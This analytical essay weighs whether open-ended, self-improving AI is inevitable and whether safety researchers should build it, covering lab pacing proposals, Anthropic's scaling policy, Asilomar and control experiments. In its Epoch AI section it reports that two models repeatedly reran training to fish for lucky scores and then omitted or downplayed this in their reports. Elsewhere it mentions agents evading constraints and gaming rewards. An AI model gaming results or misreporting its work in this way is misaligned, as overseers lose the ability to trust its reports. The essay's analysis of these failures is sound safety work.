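Whether frontier labs are already building open-ended systems depends on what counts as open-ended. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a spectrum of ways to use AI to build AI. At one end, AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to do it.

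The evidence that self-improvement is inevitable is strongest for the least dangerous kind. Routine self-improvement has already happened, so nobody can prevent it. The extreme kind has not happened, and it is the closest to open-endedness because people would no longer decide what counts as an improvement.

### How far the systems have got

AI systems do very well at research when people fix both the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast.

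Anthropic's agents also studied a safety problem: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. Anthropic calls the project open-ended, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

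Models are less reliable at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and Mythos Preview suggested a better step in 64% of them. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. People had recently published a training method in which an AI learns from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the paper, had to invent a method that was as good. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, run the experiments and interpret the results.

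Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but only 15% after allowing for the fact that its method slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, despite having written in their reasoning that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described some of its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned these runs only in passing, and Sol's report didn't mention its own repeated runs.

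Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, didn't match the paper even though they had probably seen it in training. They had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out. But the test was demanding, because it compared each model's attempt with a method that had already succeeded, and most ideas that human researchers try fail. It also covered only one method, and both labs have since released stronger models.

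Another study asked agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents this as early evidence that success on narrow, easily checked tasks makes the labs look closer to automating research than they are. The agents lacked the abilities a system would need to run an open-ended search without people setting its direction.

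Progress inside the labs may nevertheless have sped up. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase, measured before further training. Lower log-perplexity means better predictions. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14% a year.

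AI doing AI research could explain the change, but so could several other things. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training. When it solved the problem, the gains from two years of human research could have arrived at once. Broader measures of ability also show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR's researchers to explain this difference. They suggest that models vary in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which these predictions don't measure.

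The blogger nostalgebraist raises a similar doubt about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page begun in 2024). Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025, according to a broad index of capabilities. OpenAI's had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Both speedups may instead have come from learning to train models to reason, which Anthropic did later.

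METR's staff saw much more of Anthropic's internal evidence than these critics did, but they also found that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The acceleration is therefore a reason to prepare for self-improving AI to arrive soon. It doesn't show that the process has already escaped human control, and the bloggers' explanations suggest that ordinary human research may still account for much of the acceleration.

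### Six weeks and two weeks

Amodei's November essay shows that a lab can deliberately change its pace. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei saying that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called it "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

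One commenter on the post wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished training some models and been about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that the company was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what Anthropic had planned before the announcement.

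Even a genuine delay of this kind may hardly slow the technology. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Using its model, the group estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic stopped one training run but not the research that improves future runs. The company may lose much of its lead while giving everyone else very little extra time to prepare.

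Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. This could matter more, because it interrupts the loop in which one model helps to build the next. Lifland estimates that keeping up such a wait throughout the period in which AI takes over its own development would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

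Amodei wants a law that would impose a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects such a law to delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from very wide ranges, and Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The estimates still suggest that the pace of automation depends partly on rules that people could adopt.

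In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a different rule (quoted in Willison, 2026). The lab with the best model would not use that model for frontier research, but everyone else could. Howard thinks the frontier would then stop advancing by definition. That seems wrong, because a rival could use the model to build a better one. The rule would prevent the leading lab from using its best model to extend its lead, but it wouldn't necessarily slow the field. Howard doesn't want a slowdown, and offered the rule as a test of whether labs that call for one are sincere.

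OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed tying the pace of AI development to safety research. Under his proposal, which Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, labs would adopt common limits based on how well their models predict text, along with other measures. They would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea of shared measures but warns that text prediction alone is a poor basis for a limit, partly because it doesn't reflect the later training that teaches models to write code and solve problems.

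If labs adopted such limits, their progress would depend on safety researchers, because they would have to wait for safety research to succeed. But each success would also let them train a stronger model, so a better monitoring method could speed up AI even if it contained no ideas for making models more capable. Safety researchers would have to consider this new kind of capabilities spillover.

### Technologies that people held back

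Clune had trouble naming a powerful technology that humanity had passed up, but Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, suggested several in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. They include human cloning, geoengineering and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about half a million people a year. Countries have also mostly avoided genetically modifying people, even though it might have made them more competitive and no worldwide treaty stopped them.

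Her examples show that people sometimes forgo a useful technology, but the examples don't all support the same conclusion. The vaccine trials eventually resumed, so regulators only delayed them. Biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s resumed them under safety rules, so they changed how people did the work. Human cloning comes closest to a technology the world has declined to develop, but few companies expected to profit from it.

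Companies expect to profit from self-improving AI, and they could develop it in secret. Anthropic points to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify each other's restraint, but training runs use general-purpose equipment and are far easier to hide than missile silos. The rules and trust behind such treaties took decades to build. Anthropic believes a meaningful pause would require several leading labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and prove they had stopped.

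Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland disagrees and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years and the American lead isn't nearly that long. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei's two claims need separate defenses, and someone who thinks a pause is undesirable has little reason to find out whether it is feasible.

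### Does calling it inevitable help to make it so?

A prediction about what AI companies will do can affect what they do. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, cites Kaplan's argument that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while rivals continue. If every lab reasons this way, each will continue because it expects the others to, and their expectations will prove correct.

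Whether beliefs matter this much depends on what the labs want. Suppose two labs each decide whether to pause, and one of them values the possible outcomes as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **Lab continues** | 2 | 1 |

Suppose each of two labs values a joint pause at 3, continuing while its rival pauses at 2, both continuing at 1, and pausing alone at 0. If a lab thinks its rival will pause with probability p, the expected value of pausing is 3p and that of continuing is 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, so it should pause if p is more than one half. Persuading both labs that self-improving AI is inevitable lowers p, and can make them race even though both would prefer a joint pause.

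If the lab instead most wants to continue while its rival pauses, the 2 in the table becomes a 4. Continuing is then worth 1 + 3p, which is more than the 3p from pausing, however likely the rival is to pause. Such a lab would continue whether it was told that open-ended systems are inevitable or reassured that its rival would pause. Only an enforceable rule would change its choice.

Anthropic's statements fit the original table better. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But it warns that any lab that kept going while others paused could take the lead, so it fears that some rivals would rather keep going. Verification would help under either set of preferences, because labs could not continue in secret.

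Actions probably affect rivals' expectations more than essays do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence leads others to race, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. Clune's essay alone is unlikely to affect a lab's plans much, but founding Recursive gives competitors a more concrete reason to hurry.

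Builders can also make the technology harder to stop by making it cheaper. Sakana AI believes that self-improvement is possible with modest computing power, and wants countries and institutions to build their own systems even if they could never afford the largest clusters. This would spread the benefits more widely, but far more organizations would have to agree to any pause, whereas Anthropic's proposal depends on only a few labs being near the frontier. If Sakana AI succeeds, self-improving AI will be closer to inevitable, partly because researchers chose to develop a cheaper version.

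### Will it happen at the same time and in the same form?

The premise is persuasive mostly if "it will happen" is taken to mean "it will happen at the same time and in the same form". Even Clark's forecast leaves up to a 40% chance that no model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Someone certain that such a model will eventually exist could still think it matters a great deal whether it arrives in 2027 or 2035.

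A lab could automate most of its engineering while people still chose the problems and judged the results. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this future, though it also considers full self-improvement plausible. A lab could also let its systems choose their own directions, which would be close to running an open-ended search at frontier scale. Competition gives labs a strong reason to automate work that AI does faster than people. They have less reason to let AI choose the goals while models are poor at choosing them, and a rule could forbid that without banning other automation.

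It is therefore less certain that someone will build open-ended systems than that labs will use AI to improve AI. Safety researchers may have little say in whether a lab automates its coding, but what people must still approve is not yet settled.

### What inevitability implies for small projects

If frontier labs will build open-ended systems regardless, safety researchers have one less reason to abstain. But the systems that matter most will then be inside those labs, and a small project elsewhere may be studying the wrong thing. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which a small team could run, rewrote the code around a fixed model, whereas a frontier lab would retrain the model itself, using its own data and far more computing power.

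Some lessons from small systems carry over to frontier models. Sakana AI reports that in two years of building such systems it has seen agents find shortcuts around their constraints and make changes to themselves that pass benchmarks but fail in use. Fable 5, a frontier model, showed the same kind of failure when it searched for lucky training runs. Small systems can therefore give early warning of the types of failure to expect, but they can't show how often a frontier system will fail or whether a lab's safeguards will catch it. Epoch AI found Fable 5's behavior without building a self-improving system, by giving the model a task and reading its records.

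If labs will build open-ended systems regardless, it is also harder to argue that outside builders will set the field's norms. Labs that would ignore every safety researcher who asked them not to build these systems would have little reason to follow an outsider's example of how to build them carefully. They might still adopt an outsider's method for their own reasons, such as better performance or lower cost.

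Someone who is confident that frontier labs will build open-ended systems whatever safety researchers do has more reason to work on the labs' own systems than to start another company. If the labs will go ahead regardless, a new company adds a competitor, and if they might still hold back, it gives them another reason to go ahead. Recursive could be an exception if it overtakes the frontier labs and proves more careful than they are, or if it develops safeguards that they adopt.

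## Do the people who build a technology set its norms?

A company such as Recursive may develop good safeguards, but they protect people from other companies' systems only if those companies adopt them. The influence premise is that builders can get other companies to do so. They might do it by setting an example in their papers, reviewing other people's papers, writing their company's policies, threatening to leave, or advising governments. Their influence is easiest to check in papers, because anyone can see whether later researchers kept the safeguards that earlier ones used.

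### Safeguards that spread with the code

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran its agents in a sandbox, limited how long each could run, and kept a traceable record of every change. *Hyperagents* used the same three safeguards, but Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune worked on both systems, so this shows only that they continued their own practice. A better test is whether groups outside their team adopt them.

Three such groups have built on the machine, and all used sandboxes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine started from the original's code, and the notes published with the paper repeat the original's safety warning word for word, including the remark that generated code "may still behave destructively due to limitations in model capability or alignment". *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), which describes a system whose agents learn from each other's changes, reports following Zhang and colleagues in isolating every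 experiment.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also write in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that they followed the safety protocol of earlier systems, but they were stricter about network access. The original system's agents had limited access, while theirs had only a connection to the language model through the host computer.

Time limits fared less well as a safety norm. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's builders gave each agent an hour, then raised the limit to five hours in their largest experiment to avoid eliminating strong agents that needed longer. That was sensible for the search, but it means they based the limit on performance, not risk. The other two groups don't mention a time limit when they discuss safety, though they may have used one.

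All three groups recorded which agents descended from which, but these records are getting harder to use. In the original machine, each agent had one parent, so a reviewer could trace a bad change back through a single line to its source. The best agent in *Group-Evolving Agents* drew on 17 earlier agents and took 9,663 lines of added code to reach its score. When the researchers ran the original method, the best agent drew on 9 earlier agents. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, a new agent can borrow a behavior from another line of descent, but the family tree connects it only to the agent whose code it modifies, so a reviewer would have to search other records to find where the behavior came from.

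Sharing between agents can also help with repairs. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, agents with deliberately inserted bugs fixed them in an average of 1.4 rounds when they could learn from a working agent, compared with 5 rounds when they worked alone. But sharing can also spread harmful changes from one agent to another.

This is good evidence that builders' safeguards spread, because two of the groups name earlier systems as their model and the third reused the code. It is weaker evidence that builders changed anyone's mind, because the groups had reasons to use such safeguards even if they cared little about safety. Programmers commonly isolate code they don't trust, time limits save money, and the search needs a record of ancestry.

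A harder test would be a safeguard that slows the search, such as having a person read every change before an agent enters the archive. Liu and colleagues report doing no dedicated safety audits of the agents they evolved. Builders also have reasons to loosen their own restrictions. Zhang and colleagues write that *Hyperagents* is safer because people fix the rules for choosing and evaluating agents, but they also call this a limitation and suggest letting future agents change those rules. They add that current safeguards may become "strained or infeasible" as such systems grow more capable.

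Peer reviewers could require more demanding safeguards before accepting a paper. In 2020, the NeurIPS conference required papers to include a statement on broader impact, and Michael Dennis and his colleagues used theirs to discuss the risks of PAIRED. Conferences recruit reviewers mainly from people who publish in the field, so a safety researcher who builds these systems would have some say. But reviewers can't impose anything on a company that announces its results on its own website or keeps them secret.

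### Recursive's promise and its chief executive

If builders can set norms, Clune's influence should be easiest to see at Recursive, where he has promised in writing that safety will come first. Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, explained at a *Fortune* conference on December 7, 2026, why he thinks fears of self-improving AI are overblown. Lichtenberg reported his reasons in the same article as his remark about science fiction.

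Socher argued that people keep enough control because "we define the rewards" and the environments in which the AI improves, but his own example suggests otherwise. In it, an AI is told to raise a company's customer satisfaction score, and the quickest way is to create a million bots that call the service line and give perfect ratings. When told that the ratings must come from real customers, the AI offers each one a $1,000 gift certificate. People define the reward both times, and the AI still finds a way to score well without doing what they want.

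He also expects the market to keep AI safe, since a company that had spent billions on a badly misaligned system would turn it off. That is plausible when customers notice the failure and complain, but much less likely when the system appears to work well or harms people who aren't customers. Lichtenberg points out that the argument also assumes the company can still turn the system off.

Recursive has released Flint, a coding model with 40 billion parameters, and Socher hopes that letting people see it will dispel some fears. Outsiders can test a released model for harmful behavior, as Shao and colleagues did with other groups' systems. But they can learn little from the finished model about how Recursive supervises the process that produces its models, which is where self-improvement would take place.

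Socher dismissed the idea of a universal pause as "self-serving" for the companies now ahead, because it would protect their lead. He is right that an equal slowdown could do that. But Recursive is trying to catch up, so it has its own interest in opposing a pause. Neither side's interest shows whether a pause would make AI safer.

Socher acknowledged some dangers. He said that an AI trained to hack would keep getting better at it, which he called "a major issue", and he criticized labs that run large groups of agents without careful monitoring. Recursive's internal practice may also be more cautious than his fifteen minutes on stage suggest. Still, Clune writes of "tremendous risks" and says he shares the concerns of people who worry about self-improving AI, while Socher says the company has enough control. Clune's concern has evidently not become the company's public message.

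A published safety policy would be better evidence than either man's statements if it named the test results that would make the company stop and the people who would decide. Clune's essay doesn't mention one. A California law passed in 2025 requires frontier developers to publish a safety policy only if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a young company like Recursive is probably exempt. Clune could still persuade Recursive to publish one, which would show that he had some influence there.

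### Threatening to leave

Employees can change a company's policy if it can't operate without them. This happened at OpenAI in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal.

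The episode is discouraging for safety researchers because the board members who lost their seats included people who had joined partly out of concern about AI risk. In 2017, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, mainly in the hope of shaping its approach to safety and governance, and received a seat on its board. Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy, later joined the board and voted to dismiss Altman. Her formal authority had little effect once nearly all the staff sided with him. Safety researchers are usually a minority of employees, so a threat to leave would be less powerful coming from them.

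The departures from OpenAI's superalignment team in 2024 had less effect on the company, which broke up the team. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and then joined Anthropic.

Another departure that spring did change a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticizing the company, though he expected to lose his shares as a result. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them and said it wouldn't take away their shares. Kokotajlo got this result by leaving and speaking out, but he knew about the agreement only because he had worked there.

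Even when employees win, they may change only their own company, and only for a time. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

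Governments can make rules for every company, so advising them may matter more than influencing one employer. Clune says that American, European and Canadian officials have invited him to give expert input on AI risks. He doesn't say what he recommended or whether anyone acted on it. His experience as a builder probably makes officials more willing to listen, but an adviser who stops building still has that experience. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Officials also hear from builders such as Socher, who oppose a pause.

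### Anthropic as a test case

Anthropic is the largest test of whether safety-minded people can change a field by working in it. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it has argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier.

Anthropic's best evidence of influence is the responsible scaling policy it published in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, and committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. The California law, which Anthropic supported, later made part of this practice a legal duty for the largest developers.

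These policies had some practical effect. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. But the idea for such policies didn't come from builders alone, since METR, which doesn't develop frontier models, had helped work it out. Anthropic's example probably sped up the policies' adoption, though OpenAI's framework followed so soon that the company may already have been preparing it.

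In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the most demanding part of the policy, its commitments to pause unilaterally. It defends the change with Kaplan's argument that stopping alone would help nobody, and it remains open to pausing if its rivals verifiably do the same.

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers, who also cited the February decision, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. According to The Next Web, they ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. People with such different aims are unlikely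 to agree on what Anthropic should do instead, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of whether it should stop building frontier AI.

The critics have a strong point about the pause. Anthropic's willingness to stop mattered most in the situation it now faces, with dangerous abilities approaching and rivals close behind. If it keeps a safety rule only until the rule threatens its position, competitors learn that they can do the same. Similarly, other builders adopted the Darwin Gödel Machine's easy safeguards, but there is little sign that they adopted the burdensome ones.

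Anthropic can reply that it still makes some sacrifices, since it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But the company chose when to delay and for how long, so there was no commitment that outsiders could accuse it of breaking. Under the earlier policy there would have been one, because Anthropic had named in advance a condition that would require it to stop, even though it would itself have judged whether the condition was met.

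Anthropic has shown that a builder can get competitors to publish safety policies and test their models, but not that it can get them to give up a large advantage. Under competition, Anthropic withdrew its own promise to give one up. Its best defense is that a less careful company in its place would have done worse. That may be true, but its other effects also count, including the pressure it puts on rivals to move faster.

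### Why Asilomar worked

The best-known case of builders setting rules for their own field is the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA at Asilomar, a conference center in California. Biologists had just learned to join DNA from different organisms. In 1971, Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumors in rodents into human gut bacteria. Robert Pollack, who studied cancer viruses at another laboratory, heard about the plan and called him to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment.

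In 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the most worrying experiments, and researchers appear to have complied. About 140 people, most of them biologists, then met at Asilomar in February 1975. They agreed to match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment and to postpone some experiments. They also proposed using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned much of this into guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

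Asilomar supports the premise that the people who build a technology influence its norms, since people who did the experiments stopped voluntarily and helped to design workable safeguards. Someone without their technical knowledge would have struggled to propose a suitable weakened bacterium. But the process began with a call from a scientist outside Berg's laboratory, and it succeeded under conditions that AI researchers mostly lack.

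One was that few laboratories could do the work. This still holds for training the most capable AI models, which takes enormous computing power. It doesn't hold for agents that rewrite the code around an existing model. Liu and colleagues needed only eight Nvidia chips and about 40 hours for one of their main experiments, so many groups could repeat it. An agreement among a few frontier labs would leave those groups free to continue.

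The NIH also paid for much of the American biologists' research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored its guidelines. AI companies raise money from many competing investors, none of whom has that power over the whole field. Chip suppliers come closest, since most developers need their products. But chip makers earn more when AI companies buy more computing power, and Lichtenberg reports that Nvidia and AMD's investment arm both invested in Recursive.

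Finally, there was little commercial money in recombinant DNA in 1975. Genentech, the company that made it a business, was founded a year later, so scientists who paused lost some time and perhaps a discovery, but not a fortune. By contrast, investors had put $650 million into Recursive before it published its first results, so its founders would find it much harder than Berg did to stop and ask everyone else to wait.

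AI researchers tried to repeat Asilomar at a 2017 conference there, where they drew up 23 principles. One calls for strict safety and control measures for AI that recursively improves itself. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, were among the endorsers. But unlike the NIH guidelines for recombinant DNA, the principles didn't define the measures they called for and weren't a condition of any funder's support.

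### When builders adopt the norms around them

A safety researcher who joins a company to change it may come to think like the people already there. The people who object most strongly tend to leave, and those who stay have salaries, shares and friendships that make objecting harder. A researcher can also change by accepting one small exception at a time.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers found damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets as early as 1981. Each time a shuttle returned safely, they and their managers became more willing to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. On the night before *Challenger*'s last flight in 1986, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against launching in the cold. Their managers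 overruled them, and seven people died. The engineers knew more about the seals than anyone else, but they didn't control the decision, and years of accepting damage had made their warning harder to defend.

The same thing could happen to people who build self-improving AI. Every harmless run makes it easier to approve a slightly riskier one, even if the earlier runs were harmless only because the agents were weak. Good sandboxing could make this worse by preventing the small accidents that would remind people of the danger.

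Pollack and METR both influenced builders from outside, which contradicts the argument, made by defenders of taking part, that people who stay away change nothing. Joseph Rotblat is another counterexample. He was a physicist who left the atomic bomb project in 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its own, and he went on to help found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. In July 1945, seventy scientists who had stayed on the bomb project signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb before offering Japan public terms of surrender, but it didn't reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

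The reply is partly right, because outsiders usually need someone inside to act on what they say. Pollack telephoned Berg with his concerns, but only Berg could postpone the experiment. A safety researcher with authority over a system could likewise accept a warning that a colleague would ignore. This is a reason to have such people inside companies, but it depends on their power to stop the work, which a researcher who only writes code for the system may not have.

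A researcher can also guard against a gradual change in their standards by writing down which events would be reason to resign before joining the company, and giving the list to someone outside it. The shuttle engineers' idea of acceptable damage shifted from one flight to the next. A list would let both the researcher and the person holding it see how far the researcher's standards had moved.

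## What can a safety researcher do short of building at the frontier?

A safety researcher can contribute to the field without joining a company like Recursive. Evaluators with inside access can study frontier systems without building them. Other researchers can build systems too weak to do harm, build AI that works with people instead of replacing them, or build only under conditions they set in advance. All of these involve less risk than frontier work, but they help only if findings from small or restricted systems also hold for large ones.

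### Experiments on control

In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues proposed several experiments on "low-stakes but representative" systems. One is the forking experiment described earlier, in which copies of a partly finished search continue with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices).

Another uses MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind Rainbow Teaming. MAP-Elites keeps the best result found for each cell of a grid. The experimenter gives the search two lists of cells, and it must find a high-scoring result for every cell on the first list without ever finding one for any cell on the second. It can do this only by choosing which cells' contents to copy and alter next. If the cells were kinds of picture, the search might have to evolve convincing pictures of dogs and cars without ever evolving a convincing picture of a gun.

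This is hard because a search normally learns that a result scores highly by testing it, which already breaks the rule. It has to predict which changes lead towards forbidden cells, perhaps from how closely the cells are related in meaning. With pictures, an experimenter can let the search make mistakes and count them. Nobody could do that with virus designs, so it makes sense to develop the skill on pictures. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest a simpler version, in which a search must find as many new behaviors as possible without ever trying one that hits a wall.

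Agents trained in simulation can fail in the real world. Researchers could also study this problem by training agents in a rough simulator and testing them in a more exact one that stands in for reality. With POET, they could change some physical constants of the obstacle course, or rebuild it in a more realistic physics engine, and see whether the walkers could still cross it. This is much quicker than building robots and real courses, but Ecoffet and colleagues concede that it doesn't fully represent the move from simulation to reality.

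Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reviewed these ideas in *Alignment Newsletter #115*. He was glad that people were working on safety in open-ended search, but expected the work to look much like safety work on ordinary reinforcement learning, differing "in difficulty" rather than in kind. He was most excited about studying how environments shape the agents that train in them, and asked what an environment would need to contain to make its agents risk-averse.

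If Shah is right, safety researchers can learn much of what they need from ordinary agents and have less reason to build open-ended ones. A commenter inclined to agree with him wondered whether open-ended search had any distinctive features. ACES, the puzzle generator that filled its archive with puzzles that only seemed varied, suggests that an archive that can be corrupted is one. Ordinary agents have no such archive, so researchers can study some problems only in a system that keeps one.

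### What replays have found

The forking proposal drew on earlier work with digital organisms. In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (2004), Wagenaar and Adami evolved clones of whole populations and moved them to new environments. The clones adapted quickly, but their history still affected their fitness, especially when the new environment resembled the old one.

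In *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, Ferguson and Ofria (2023) had digital organisms follow a path with left and right turns. A number signaled each turn, but the numbers for left and right changed with every birth, so each organism had to learn them during its life. Only 16 of 200 populations evolved this ability. Most of the others relied on making mistakes and correcting them.

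Ferguson and Ofria then chose four lineages that had succeeded and restarted evolution 50 times from every 50th step of each. In one lineage, learning had first appeared at step 537:

| Starting point of the replays | Replays that evolved learning |
|---|---|
| Original ancestor | 8% |
| Step 400 | 20% |
| Step 450 | 44% |
| Step 500 | 84% |

By step 500, learning was very likely to evolve, although no organism in the lineage had yet learned anything. Some of the sharpest rises in that likelihood came from single mutations that looked unimportant when they happened. Ferguson (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution*, found such mutations in every lineage he studied.

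A dangerous trait could arise in the same way. Watching the agents' current behavior would give little warning of it, but replaying the search from a saved point might show the trait appearing in many of the copies. This useful lesson for safety came from researchers studying evolution.

However, replaying one lineage 50 times from each of 20 points takes 1,000 extra runs, which nobody could afford with a frontier model. Fifty copies can also miss rare outcomes. If 1% of futures are disastrous, the chance that none of the 50 copies shows one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A researcher would need 299 copies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

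What a researcher copies also affects the answer. In *Summarizing Populations*, Escondo and Ferguson ran more than 176 million replays of a very simple evolving system to compare methods. Copying an ancestor of the eventual winner, as Ferguson and Ofria did, made the outcome look more likely than it was, while copying the most common organism of the time made it look less likely. Someone forking an open-ended AI system should therefore copy the whole archive, not just the best agent.

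Researchers also can't count on repeating a run exactly if they don't give the language model a random seed. *Habitats* (2026), which evolves agents' objectives, fixes the random seeds in its own code but doesn't pass one to the commercial model it uses. In *AgentGA* (2026), two agents with the same starting point can search in quite different directions if they read different files first. Forking still works, since the copies are meant to differ. But to find out what caused a failure, a researcher has to compare many runs, because rerunning it with one thing changed may not keep everything else the same.

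Two recent experiments suggest that people may be able to predict what a search will achieve without predicting how. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* took 36 moments when a search had found a new best program and, for each, gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically scored about three quarters as high as the original. The experiment repeated only single steps of a search, so it doesn't show whether whole runs would reach similar results.

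The other experiment did compare whole runs. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. In each round, a language model evolved a program to beat all the previous winners. Across 96 runs with different starting programs, the winners came to perform more alike against human-written opponents, while their code stayed just as varied. The convergence in performance was weak and showed up only when Kumar and colleagues combined many runs. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer who understood the code from one run might have to start again with the next, even if the two programs behaved similarly.

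The study of coding agents also comes close to the experiment with two simulators. Its researchers gave the searches scores from public programming-contest tests, then scored the results on hidden tests. Two of the four search systems overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while it lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the hidden tests for the same problem, so one system's success is weak evidence of another's, even on the same task.

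No one seems to have published results from the test with forbidden cells since 2020. It needs little computing power, so a safety researcher could run it without joining a company.

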